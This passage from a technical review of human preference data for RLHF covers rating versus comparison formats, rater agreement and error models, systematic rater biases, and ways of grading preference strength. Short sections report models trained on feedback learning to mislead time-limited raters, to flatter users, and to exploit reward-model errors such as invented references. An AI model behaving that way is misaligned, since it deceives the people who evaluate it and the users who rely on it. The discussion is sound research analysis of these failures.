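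| Result from ratings | Comparison: equal | Comparison: answer 1 | Comparison: answer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Answer 1 | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Answer 2 | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

Scoring and comparing gave the same result for only 40.6% of the pairs. Given how often each format produced each result, they would agree on about 33% by chance. Bansal and colleagues conclude that people perceive quality differently depending on the format.

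The table supports a milder reading. In 45% of pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a preference. The two formats produced opposite preferences in 14.2% of pairs, about a third of those where both produced a preference. Ties are common with ratings because a seven-point scale has few levels and most answers scored above 4.

Different people also supplied the ratings and the comparisons, so some of the mismatch must come from ordinary disagreement between people. Bansal and colleagues checked how well a fourth worker's comparisons matched the majority of the other three, with half a point when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. By the same rule, the ratings and comparisons in the table have 63.1% agreement, so the two formats agreed about as well as people using a single format did. The formats may still have added some disagreement, because the ratings and comparisons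 were both combined across workers, and two combined judgements should match better than a combined judgement and a single one.

Bansal and colleagues also collected ratings and comparisons from GPT-3.5-Turbo, where differences between people can't explain disagreement between the two formats. The formats disagreed for 58% of about 42,000 pairs, again mostly because only one of them produced a tie. They favoured opposite responses in 8.9% of pairs. In a smaller test, GPT-4's ratings and comparisons disagreed for 50% of pairs.

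Contradictions were more common when two answers were close in quality. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people then rely on one feature of the answers, and that the format influences which one. They asked some workers for their reasons. In one case, workers who compared the answers preferred one because it was dense and found the other dull, while workers who rated them separately marked the dense one down for its density and for not following the instructions. A few such cases can't establish a general pattern, and the paper's abstract mentions another in which the raters favoured density instead.

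The choice of format also affected the trained models. Bansal and colleagues used GPT-3.5-Turbo's judgements to train one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons. For each of 553 new prompts, Alpaca-7B generated 64 answers, and each reward model picked the best. People then judged the picks against answers from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

| How people judged the picks | Gain in win rate, reward model trained on ratings | Gain in win rate, reward model trained on comparisons |
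|---|---|---|
| By comparing | 5.3 points | 11.2 points |
| By rating | 5.0 points | 4.3 points |

The gains are relative to a randomly chosen Alpaca answer. Bansal and colleagues conclude that each form of evaluation favours the model trained on the same kind of feedback, but the 0.7-point difference in the bottom row is too small to be good evidence of this for ratings. A safer conclusion is that the comparison-trained model looked clearly better to people who compared answers and no better to people who rated them. That model also learned from more judgements, about 46,500 comparisons against 24,600 ratings, so its advantage may not be due to the format alone.

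### Preference reversals

Psychologists had found much stronger evidence that preferences depend on the form of the question. In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed students pairs of bets, one fairly safe and the other with a larger prize, and asked them to choose one from each pair. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The risky bet gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The average winnings were almost equal, at $3.95 and $3.94. Later, the students saw each bet separately and stated the lowest price for which they would sell it.

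Many students chose the safe bet but put a higher price on the risky one. Of 173 students, 127 did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safe bet. Differences between people didn't cause these reversals, because each student had contradicted their own choice. Carelessness didn't cause them either, because random mistakes would produce reversals in both directions, and few students chose the risky bet while pricing the safe one higher. The data from Bansal and colleagues can't be used to test for carelessness in this way, because "answer 1" and "answer 2" are arbitrary labels.

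Economists were sceptical, and in 1979 David Grether and Charles Plott set out to show that the effect came from poor experiments. It persisted even when they paid people according to their answers. The usual explanation is that people asked to price a bet start from the sums in it and adjust too little for the odds. In 1990, Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman estimated that about two thirds of the reversals arose because people overpriced the risky bet.

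If that is right, the formats can differ in bias as well as noise. A question can make one feature of an option count for more, and collecting more answers would reduce the noise but not the resulting bias. The same bias may not affect 1-to-7 ratings of chatbots, since those ratings aren't prices. But it could affect any method that asks raters to state the strength of their preferences in money, particularly when the answers they judge contain prices or other sums of money.

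### Seeing one option or two

In Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiment, people either chose between two bets or priced one bet at a time, so the number of bets shown and the type of answer changed together. In 1996, the psychologist Christopher Hsee separated the two by asking for a price every time. Students imagined shopping for a second-hand music dictionary. Some saw only one of the dictionaries below, and others saw both.

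| Dictionary | Average price offered, seen alone | Average price offered, seen together |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 entries, like new | $24 | $19 |
| 20,000 entries, torn cover | $20 | $27 |

Hsee's explanation is that some features are hard to evaluate without a comparison. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but a torn cover is clearly a defect. People who see only one of the dictionaries therefore judge it mainly on the condition of its cover, while people who see both can tell that one has twice as many entries.

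Hsee found the same pattern when people set salaries for two programmers. One had excellent grades but had written only 10 programs in the relevant language, and the other had mediocre grades but had written 70. People who saw only one candidate offered about $33,000 to the one with better grades and about $27,000 to the more experienced one, but people who saw both offered the more experienced one about $2,000 more.

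Bansal and colleagues ran a similar test on chatbot answers. They compared preferences based on 1-to-7 ratings of two answers shown together with preferences based on ratings of each answer separately. The preferences differed for 58% of the 500 pairs, about as often as preferences based on ratings differed from those based on direct comparisons. Both sets of ratings used the same scale, so the response format can't explain the difference. But the test did not measure how often preferences would differ if people repeated the separate ratings, so it is unclear how much of the 58% comes from showing the answers together.

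In Hsee's examples, people made better decisions when they saw both options. Comparing two dictionaries drew their attention to the number of entries, which matters more than the cover. Similarly, a rater who sees only one chatbot answer about a drug may notice its friendly tone and miss that the dose is wrong. A second answer with a different dose would give the rater a reason to check.

Seeing two options together can also exaggerate differences that people would not otherwise notice. Hsee and Jiaying Zhang called this distinction bias in 2004. Their usual illustration is a shopper who compares two televisions in a store and pays extra for a slightly better picture, then takes the set home and never sees the other one again. Chatbot users are like the shopper at home because they normally see one answer at a time. A rater who sees two answers may prefer the one with slightly more detail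 or neater formatting, and training would then reward a difference that users barely experience.

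## How consistent are raters, and what do their inconsistencies do to the objective?

When two people choose differently between the same answers, they may want different things, or one of them may have made a mistake. Measuring agreement between raters can't distinguish these cases. Researchers therefore also check whether raters repeat their own earlier choices, and whether those choices are transitive, meaning that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Judgements can pass all these checks and still be inaccurate. For example, raters who always picked the longer answer would repeat their choices, choose transitively and agree with each other.

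### How often two raters agree

Two people who chose by tossing coins would agree half the time, so researchers usually correct for chance. A common correction is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures agreement between raters, corrected for chance. It is 0 when they agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. If two raters each pick the first answer 90% of the time, they will agree on 82% of pairs by chance, so an observed agreement of 85% gives a kappa of only 0.17.

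*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) measured agreement among sixteen experts, all with at least a master's degree, who compared 5,651 pairs of research reports written by AI systems. Three experts judged each pair, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.43 overall, 0.50 for law and regulation, and 0.35 for the arts. The choices were hard because the researchers had kept only the two best reports on each question.

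Agreement can be much lower on matters of taste and feeling. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) asked five professional designers per prompt to compare graphic designs by four image models. Their figures imply that two designers picked the same image about 58% of the time. *AttuneBench* (2026) reports the same average agreement among three people judging emotional conversations with chatbots, and *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) reports 56% for the persuasiveness of arguments.

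| What people compared | Agreement between two raters | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| AI research reports (2026) | 71% | 0.43 |
| Graphic designs (2026) | 58% | 0.15 |
| Emotional conversations (2026) | 58% | 0.14 |
| Persuasive arguments (2026) | 56% | 0.12 |
| InstructGPT answers (2022) | 73% | 0.45 |

The kappas for designs, arguments and InstructGPT are based on a chance agreement of 50%. The table shows no sign that raters have become more consistent since 2022, although newer comparisons may be harder because good models make fewer obvious mistakes.

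Majority votes also need correcting for chance. In the design study, an average of 74% of the five designers sided with the majority, which sounds high. But five votes can't split more evenly than three to two, and five people tossing coins would average 69%. (The paper gives 62.5%, which is actually the probability of a three-to-two split.)

When raters can declare a tie, much of their disagreement is about whether there is any difference between the answers. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people judged 120 pairs of answers, and in 63% of their disagreements one person declared a tie while the other chose an answer. When both people chose an answer, kappa averaged 0.68. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) reports a similar pattern for two groups of raters, who gave the same verdict on 70% of 209 pairs and opposite verdicts on only 4.5%.

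Some datasets report far higher agreement because their developers removed disagreement first. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) asked three to five people to judge each pair of answers on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The raw judgements had a kappa of 0.49, weighted to count large disagreements most. The team then kept the three most similar judgements of each pair and dropped pairs where even those three were far apart, which raised kappa to 0.84. Also dropping pairs whose average rounded to zero raised it to 0.88.

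*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports agreement of 0.89 for more than 40,000 pairs after similar filtering. Given judgements of −3, −2, 1, 2 and 3, these rules keep only 1, 2 and 3. They remove the two raters who clearly preferred the first answer and leave three who all prefer the second.

### How often raters agree with themselves

Few preference datasets include repeated judgements by the same person, but *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports some. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, where one answer drew on stored memories about them and the other did not. Three days later, ten participants judged some of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 pairs.

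The raters repeated 74% of their "much better" choices and 59% of their "slightly better" ones. People may waver more over close pairs, but with only 75 pairs, the difference could be due to chance. The overall figure is also uncertain by about 11 points either way. Some of the mismatches may be milder than reversals, since a later verdict of "about the same" also counted as a mismatch.

A simple model converts this figure into an error rate. Suppose that on each occasion a person has an independent probability e of picking the answer they don't really prefer. The two choices match if both are right or both are wrong, so

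repeat agreement = (1 − e)² + e² = 1 − 2e(1 − e)

Repeat agreement of 68% corresponds to an error rate e of 0.2, or one wrong choice in five. The true error rate could be higher if people remembered their first choice and repeated it.

The same person may also score similar items differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched two datasets for pairs of similar items that the same person had rated on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, a dataset of chatbot conversations, scores for nearly identical items differed by at least 15 points in 20% of 683 cases. One person rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a polite greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

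Ghafouri and colleagues think that this person had no real preference to report. Survey researchers call such responses non-attitudes, after work by the political scientist Philip Converse in 1964. The team examined 44 contradictory ratings of identical items. They classified 57% as non-attitudes and another 32% as what they call constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever seems important. These percentages cover only contradictory ratings, so they don't show how common non-attitudes are among all ratings.

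AI judges can be inconsistent too. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports that Qwen 3, the most reliable model it tested on a benchmark of chatbot answers, gave the same verdict in all three identical runs only 61% of the time.

### Cycles in a rater's choices

Checking whether a rater's choices are transitive can reveal mistakes without repeating a question. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) recommends this as a cheaper alternative to repeated judgements. If a rater has a fixed order of A, B and C and makes a mistake on each pair with probability e, the three choices form a cycle with probability e(1 − e). This is half the probability that a repeated choice would contradict the first one. An e of 0.2 would produce cycles in 16% of triples, compared with 25% for random choice. Real raters probably produce fewer cycles than the formula predicts, because they are less likely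 to make a mistake between A and C, which are furthest apart.

The designers in Zhu and colleagues' study produced no cycles in 3,600 sets of comparisons, each covering four images. Even a 1% error rate on each pair would produce about 140 cycles on average. The most likely explanation is the procedure, in which designers kept comparing images until their ranking settled.

The majority preferences of five designers formed cycles on 6% to 15% of prompts, depending on the criterion, compared with 21% for people choosing at random. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the designers shared a weak common taste and had not split into factions. But this test can't detect a split into two factions. If three designers share one ranking and two share the opposite one, the majority always matches the ranking of the three, so no cycle appears.

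Allowing ties makes transitivity harder to satisfy. In *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing* (2021), the combined judgements of crowd workers comparing search results were transitive for 96% of triples when workers had to choose one, and for 75% when they could declare a tie. Even a careful rater may see no difference between A and B or between B and C, yet notice that A is better than C because two small differences have added up.

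### Mistakes and differences of opinion

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined why raters disagree in two datasets, MultiPref (10,000 pairs) and HelpSteer2 (12,000 pairs). They counted a pair as divided if raters preferred different answers and at least one preference was more than slight. Divided pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. They then read samples of these pairs and labelled the likely causes, often more than one per pair.

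| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Factual or other errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that factors such as style and vague prompts influence more than 75% of disagreements, and that most disagreement reflects individual preference rather than raters' mistakes. But they inferred these causes from the text without asking the raters for their reasons. They also had no repeated judgements, so they couldn't tell whether a rater who chose the shorter answer would choose it again.

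Raters may also interpret the same question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one person and emotionally supportive to another. Each may apply their own meaning consistently, so repeated judgements wouldn't reveal the problem. Clearer instructions would fix this, but they wouldn't remove a real difference in values.

A developer who measured both kinds of agreement could estimate how much disagreement comes from mistakes. If every rater makes independent mistakes at rate e and each answer wins about half the time, then

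observed kappa = (1 − 2e)² × the kappa that error-free raters would have

If e is 0.2, the multiplier is 0.36, so two people with identical preferences would have a kappa of 0.36, or 68% agreement. Mistakes alone could explain the experts' kappa of 0.43 if e were 0.17. For the designers, e would have to be 0.31. Professionals seem unlikely to be that careless, so the designers probably differed in taste as well.

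The cause of disagreement also affects how well a model could predict raters' choices. The study of research reports treats the experts' 71.4% agreement as a practical upper limit for any model trained on their judgements. This is correct if the experts were certain about some pairs and effectively chose at random on the others. But if, in every pair, 83% of experts would prefer the same report, two experts would also agree about 71% of the time, and a perfect model could predict the majority choice of three experts 92% of the time. The best model in the study reached 66%, so it may have more room for improvement than the 71.4% limit suggests.

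Standard reward models hide much of this disagreement. Zhang and colleagues trained one on HelpSteer2 after combining each answer's ratings into a single label. The model's scores for two answers differed by an average of 1.57 when raters agreed on which was better, 1.34 when they had strong preferences in opposite directions, and 0.86 when they agreed on a tie. A policy trained on these scores would therefore be rewarded almost as much for an answer that strongly divided the raters as for one they all preferred.

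### What random mistakes do to the scores

Suppose raters would choose A over B with probability p if they made no mistakes, and random mistakes reverse a share e of their choices. A then wins if a rater prefers it and makes no mistake, or prefers B and makes one:

new win rate = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p

If e is below 0.5, the answer that would have won still wins with enough data. But the score difference that a Bradley-Terry model learns becomes smaller. For e = 0.2:

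| Win rate without mistakes | True score difference | Win rate with mistakes | Learned score difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 53% | 0.12 |
| 73% | 0.99 | 64% | 0.57 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 74% | 1.05 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 79% | 1.35 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 80% | 1.38 |

Random mistakes shrink large differences by a greater proportion than small ones. In the table, the difference at 99% is 4.6 times the difference at 73% before the mistakes and only 2.4 times afterwards. No pair can have a learned difference above 1.39, because even a unanimous preference produces a win rate of only 80%. Shrinking every difference by the same proportion would do little harm, because it would have the same effect as a stronger KL penalty and a developer could correct it by weakening the penalty.

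The mistakes considered here are equally likely on close and clear pairs, unlike the wavering that can reveal preference strength. Christiano and colleagues allowed for such mistakes in 2017 by assuming that a person answered at random 10% of the time, which corresponds to an error rate e of 0.05. A developer who knows e can include it in the predicted win rate and recover the original score differences, but setting e too high makes the model exaggerate them.

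A single correction isn't enough if error rates vary between prompts. Suppose the better answer would win 90% of the time without rater errors on both an easy prompt and a hard one, but raters make mistakes 5% of the time on the easy prompt and 30% of the time on the hard one. The learned score differences are 1.82 and 0.66, although the true difference is 2.20 for both. An update that switched to the better answer on one easy prompt and to the worse answer on two hard ones would gain 1.82 and lose 1.33, so training would favour it, even though the true gain is 2.20 and the true loss is 4.39. Higher error rates therefore unintentionally reduce the weight that training gives to hard prompts.

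### Mistakes that more data does not remove

Random mistakes rarely change which answer wins in a large dataset. Systematic mistakes push many raters in the same direction, so they remain however much data a developer collects. If 65% of raters choose the longer of two equally good answers, a reward model fitted to their choices will score the longer one 0.62 points higher, and collecting a million comparisons will only make that estimate more precise.

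Length is among the best-documented influences on raters' judgements. OpenAI's summarisation project found that raters favoured longer summaries. Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained policies with a reward based only on length and reproduced most of the improvement that ordinary RLHF had achieved in their tests. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that some users want more detail, so a preference for length isn't always a mistake, but it is one when raters take length as a sign of quality that the answer doesn't have.

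Assertive wording can lead raters to perceive fewer factual errors. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found this in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* by having language models write answers that varied in assertiveness and complexity, then asking people to mark the errors. They also found that overall quality scores gave too little weight to factual accuracy, and reported preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models more assertive.

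Raters also tend to like answers that agree with them. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that matching a user's views made an answer more likely to win in Anthropic's comparison data. People sometimes preferred a well-written answer that confirmed a false belief over a correct answer. In experiments with 1,604 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), participants rated flattering answers higher in quality and trusted them more, although these answers made them less willing to repair conflicts with others.

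The order in which people see answers seems to matter less. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the answer shown second won 41.6% of the time and the one shown first 36.5%. The researchers note that stronger models may have written more of the answers shown second, so the 5.1-point gap may overstate the effect. Some AI judges are much more sensitive to order. When Zhu and colleagues swapped the order of two images, six AI judges picked the same position again, and so the other image, in 44% to 87% of pairs. As with ratings, randomising the order turns this bias into random error.

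Fatigue can increase both kinds of error. Survey researchers call it "satisficing" when people give an answer that merely seems acceptable because a careful one takes too much effort. A tired rater may click at random, or judge two long reports by their headings. If a developer always puts the longest tasks at the end of a session, those tasks will have the highest error rate and the optimiser will give them less weight.

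Raters can't spot some errors however hard they try. Someone who doesn't know the correct dose of a drug won't know to mark down a wrong one. HelpSteer3 required relevant degrees for science questions and encouraged raters to check claims online. Online checks can catch some factual errors, but they may not expose a subtle bug in a long program.

### How optimisation finds the mistakes

A rare mistake in a reward model can become common in the answers that users see. Suppose the reward model gives its highest scores to answers with impressive but invented references, and the policy writes such an answer once in 1,000 attempts. If a system writes ten answers to each prompt and returns the highest-scoring one, about 1% of the returned answers will have invented references. If it writes 1,000 answers, the share rises to 63%. Reinforcement learning can raise the share further, because it trains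 the policy to write more of whatever scored well.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They couldn't afford to ask people about every answer, so a large reward model stood in for people and supplied the labels. They trained smaller reward models on those labels, optimised against them, and checked the results with the large one. For the method that returns the best of several answers, the true reward followed the curve

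true reward = d(a − b·d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, a determines the early improvement, and b determines how quickly errors take over. If a is 1 and b is 0.1, the true reward peaks at 2.5 when d is 5 and falls back to 0 when d is 10. The smaller model's score goes on rising past the peak. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with ln d in place of the second d. Larger reward models and more data allowed more optimisation before quality fell.

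DPO shows the same pattern, although it has no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov and colleagues reported in 2024 that quality could fall even before training had finished its first pass through the data.

These experiments measure how far a reward model departs from its labels, but not errors in the labels, because Gao and colleagues treated the large model's judgements as correct by definition. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested what happens when human raters make mistakes. Raters with limited time judged answers to reading questions and programming problems. RLHF made the models better at convincing the raters but no better at the tasks. The rate at which raters accepted wrong answers rose by 24% for the reading questions and 18% for the programs.

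A better reward model would not solve this problem, because it would learn more accurately which wrong answers people accept, and the policy would then produce more of them. A stronger KL penalty limits the damage, but it also limits real improvements. A reward based on users' approval appears to have contributed to the flattery in OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update of 2025, which suggests how this can happen in a product.

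### Raters who hand the work to AI

Some judgements collected as human data come from AI. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that companies working for OpenAI dismissed several contractors for using AI to do their work. According to an internal document, these projects can include more than 10,000 contractors. One contractor told Cox that "tons" of people had been caught. Another, who had used AI for a "little boost", shared what they said was their termination letter. Mercor, which had employed two of the contractors, said it prohibits AI use and removes anyone it catches.

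To detect AI use by raters, reviewers look for repetitive wording, typical AI punctuation and work finished suspiciously fast. Most of these signs appear in written comments, so a rater who asks a chatbot which answer is better and then selects that answer may show no sign except speed. Reviewers are not allowed to use AI-detection software, which their instructions describe as unreliable, or to tell raters what made them suspicious.

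The report doesn't establish how common the practice is. In an older study of a different task, summarisation, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) estimated that 33% to 46% of crowd workers had used a language model.

Raters who use AI can make a dataset look more consistent while reducing the human judgement in it. If two raters ask the same chatbot, they will often agree, even when the chatbot is wrong. This raises kappa, and a check that removes raters who disagree with the majority may remove the ones doing their own work. The developer also pays human prices for AI judgements, and may mistake the chatbot's preferences for those of people.

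Cox also spoke to a contractor who had worked on models for various AI companies and who either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst answer. If 10% of raters always pick the worse answer, e rises by up to 0.10, compared with up to 0.05 if they choose at random, because a random choice is right half the time. The contractor doubted that their answers made much difference among those of hundreds of other raters, which is probably true if few of them do the same.

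### What quality control can repair

Asking several people about each pair is the most direct remedy for random mistakes. If raters with the same preferences make independent mistakes 20% of the time, the majority of three is wrong 10% of the time and the majority of five 6%. But training on the majority's choice alone discards information about how close the vote was. For pairs near an even split, reducing three labels to a majority loses about 25% of their information about the score difference. Zhang and colleagues keep all the labels and train a reward model to predict a distribution of scores. Their model was better than standard ones at detecting pairs on which raters disagree.

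On a fixed budget, repeating labels also leaves the reward model fewer distinct pairs to learn from. A compromise is to repeat a small sample to measure error rates and spend the rest of the budget on new pairs. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) uses a suitable design, although its raters judged how similar two answers were rather than which was better. They saw some pairs again after a long delay, with the answers in reverse order. Other pairs contained two identical answers, which exposed raters who weren't paying attention.

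A statistical model can estimate each rater's reliability from how often they agree with others, as A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene proposed in 1979. The best weight for a rater with error rate e is then ln((1 − e)/e). This gives 2.9 for a rater who is wrong 5% of the time and 1.4 for one who is wrong 20% of the time, so one rater of the first kind can outvote two of the second. But a rater with unusual preferences also looks unreliable. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* left out one of its six raters, who agreed with the other five less than they agreed with each other. Repeated judgements could have shown whether this person was careless or had consistent but different tastes.

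Screening has the same problem. Ghafouri and colleagues ranked raters by how often they contradicted themselves on similar prompts in PluriHarms, a dataset about harmful requests. The more consistent half rated prompts 13 points more harmful on a 100-point scale, and removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The scale may explain part of this, because someone who rates nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to contradict themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce better reward models. They also found that demographic and psychological traits hardly predicted inconsistency, so a developer can't use a questionnaire about such traits to screen for it in advance.

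Training raters can make them apply the developer's standards more consistently. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that labellers on OpenAI's summarisation project agreed with the researchers 77% of the time. The researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time, so further training could hardly have raised the labellers' agreement with them much. Training also changes whose preferences the data represents. That is appropriate when the data is meant to teach a safety policy the developer has chosen, but less so when it is meant to show what users like.

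Raters who can abstain don't have to invent a preference. The HelpSteer2 team left out a tie option so that raters would look closely at small differences. Forced choices do little harm if indifferent raters split evenly, because an even split correctly pulls the two answers' scores together. But these raters may instead choose by length or position. In the HelpSteer2 data, most of the advantage for the answer shown second came from "slightly better" verdicts, which favoured it by 18.5% to 14.8%.

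Ties help only if the developer uses them in training. Suppose 40 raters prefer A, 20 prefer B and 40 call a tie. Dropping the ties gives A a win rate of 67% and a score difference of 0.69. Counting each tie as half a win for each answer gives 60% and 0.41. Raters also need a separate way to report that they can't judge, so that the developer can record a tie when a rater means "these answers are equally good" and send the comparison to an expert when the rater means "I don't know which dose is right".

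None of these methods corrects an error that every rater shares. Raters need better evidence to catch those errors, such as test results for a program or sources for a medical claim. AI assistance can supply some of it. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that combining people, language models and retrieved examples reached 93% agreement on objective questions and 84% on subjective ones, compared with 81% and 76% for people alone. Part of that gain could come from people adopting the same AI suggestions. A developer can check by giving raters answers with known errors and counting how many errors they catch with and without assistance.

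## What is gained by asking how much better?

A rater who has just compared two answers usually has some idea of how much better one is, and recording it takes little extra effort. The rater can mark the better answer as "slightly" or "much" better, or state how much money the improvement would be worth. The rater still sees both answers together, which seemed to account for much of the benefit of comparing. But the grade or sum gives an optimiser new information only if a larger one reliably means a larger improvement, whatever the prompt.

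### Margins, weights and soft labels

Meta's raters for its Llama 2 models picked the better of two answers and then chose one of four grades, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better / unsure". *Llama 2* (2023) describes how the company added the grade to the reward model's loss, which became

−ln σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m )

where m is a margin that rises with the grade. One set of margins that Meta tried was 3, 2, 1 and 0.

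Suppose 73% of raters prefer A to B. If every rater on both sides calls the difference negligible, the margin is 0 and the fitted gap between the scores is 1.0, the same as without grades. If every rater calls it significant, the gap is 3.5.

Meta found that margins made the reward model more accurate on pairs that raters considered clearly different, and that larger margins helped more. The margins also pushed scores towards two extremes. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so the improvement doesn't show that the new distances between them were right. Lambert reports that Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because its benefit had diminished, and that no method of using preference strength has become standard. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) note in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* that Meta treated the top two grades of the Llama 3 data as equal and discarded the rest.

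*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) replaces hand-picked margins with an estimate of how strong each preference is. This improved the reward model when applied to all the data, but made little difference on the tenth of pairs with the strongest preferences. The method computes strength from the existing preference data, so it adds no new human judgement of strength.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes two other ways to use grades. The HelpSteer2 team multiplied each row's loss by 1, 2 or 3, which has the same effect as entering stronger preferences in the dataset two or three times. Other developers use soft labels, which treat a grade as a win rate, such as 75% for "slightly better" and 95% for "significantly better".

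These methods can disagree about which answer is better. In the earlier population, 60% preferred A by 0.1 units of utility and 40% preferred B by 0.9, so B was better on average. Suppose the majority marks A "slightly better" and the minority marks B "significantly better".

| Use of the grades | Fitted scores |
|---|---|
| None | A ahead by 0.41 |
| Margins of 1 and 3 | A ahead by 0.40 |
| Soft labels of 75% and 95% | B ahead by 0.12 |
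| Weights of 1 and 3 | B ahead by 0.69 |

Margins hardly help here because one choice can never push the scores apart with a force above 1, however large its margin. When the scores are level, margins raise the force of each minority choice from 0.5 to 0.95, but they also raise that of each majority choice to 0.73. The majority therefore still wins, by 0.44 (0.6 × 0.73) to 0.38 (0.4 × 0.95). Weights have no such limit, so with them a small group with strong preferences can outweigh a large group with mild ones.

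### Learning the thresholds between grades

Afsharrad and colleagues object that developers choose margins, weights and soft labels by hand, without a model of how people pick a grade. Their alternative is ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. It assumes that a rater perceives the true score difference s plus some logistic noise, and that thresholds divide these perceptions into grades. If ζₖ is the upper threshold of grade k, then

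P(grade k or lower) = σ( ζₖ − s )

Suppose a seven-point scale runs from "B much better" to "A much better", with invented thresholds at −3, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 3. If A's score is 1 point higher than B's, the model predicts that 12% of raters will call A much better, 26% better and 24% slightly better, while 20% will call it a tie and 18% will prefer B. Training adjusts the scores and thresholds together to make the recorded grades as probable as possible. With these thresholds, the population split 60% to 40% would put B's score 0.5 above A's.

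Here too, the scores and thresholds can grow without limit. If the scores place every pair in the right grade, multiplying all the scores and thresholds by the same number above 1 always reduces the loss. Afsharrad and colleagues therefore added a penalty for large thresholds.

They trained reward models on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, starting from three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and used two benchmarks to test how often the reward models ranked answers correctly. The figures below are their results averaged over the 12 combinations of dataset, starting model and benchmark.

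| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinal regression, same thresholds whichever answer wins | 71.1% |
| Weights | 69.4% |
| Margins | 69.1% |
| Ordinal regression, separate penalty at each threshold | 68.0% |
| Ordinal regression, different thresholds for each direction | 67.6% |
| Soft labels | 66.8% |

The version with symmetric thresholds had the highest accuracy in 7 of the 12 combinations. The other two versions did worse on average than margins or weights, so learning the thresholds from data does not guarantee a better reward model.

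On one benchmark, the symmetric version made 282 errors, compared with 433 for a reward model trained on plain choices. When it was wrong, it scored the worse answer 0.5 points too high on average, compared with 3.8 for the other model. The second result is hard to interpret because the penalty on thresholds also keeps the scores small, so a gap of 0.5 may be as serious as a larger gap on another scale.

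The symmetric version also learned something about preference strength. On 448 test pairs from HelpSteer2, it predicted the exact grade 30% of the time and came within one grade 73% of the time. Always predicting a tie would come within one grade about 55% of the time. Reward models trained with margins, weights or soft labels came within one grade less than 50% of the time, even with thresholds fitted to their scores.

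Accuracy benchmarks are a poor test of whether the distances between scores are right. When Afsharrad and colleagues changed every training label by one grade, accuracy on one benchmark stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for the original labels. They explain that the learned thresholds absorb such shifts. But the benchmark measures only which answer scores higher, so a reward model with badly distorted distances could also do well on it.

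Ordinal regression uses the same thresholds for every prompt, which provides a common unit only if raters grade all prompts by the same standard. A rater who judges each pair by what is usual for that kind of prompt may grade one poem "much better" than another and give the same grade to a response that corrects a drug dose. The top grade also covers every difference above a certain size. Suppose raters give it to a medical correction worth 100 units and mark style improvements worth 0.2 units each as "slightly better". If those grades have weights of 3 and 1, four style improvements outweigh the correction, although together they are worth only 0.8 units.

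### Finer grades and ties

Liu and colleagues interpret a grade as an estimate of how many people would agree. They suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer the answer. Their theory assumes that labels average out to the true share of people who would prefer it, whatever grades raters can choose from.

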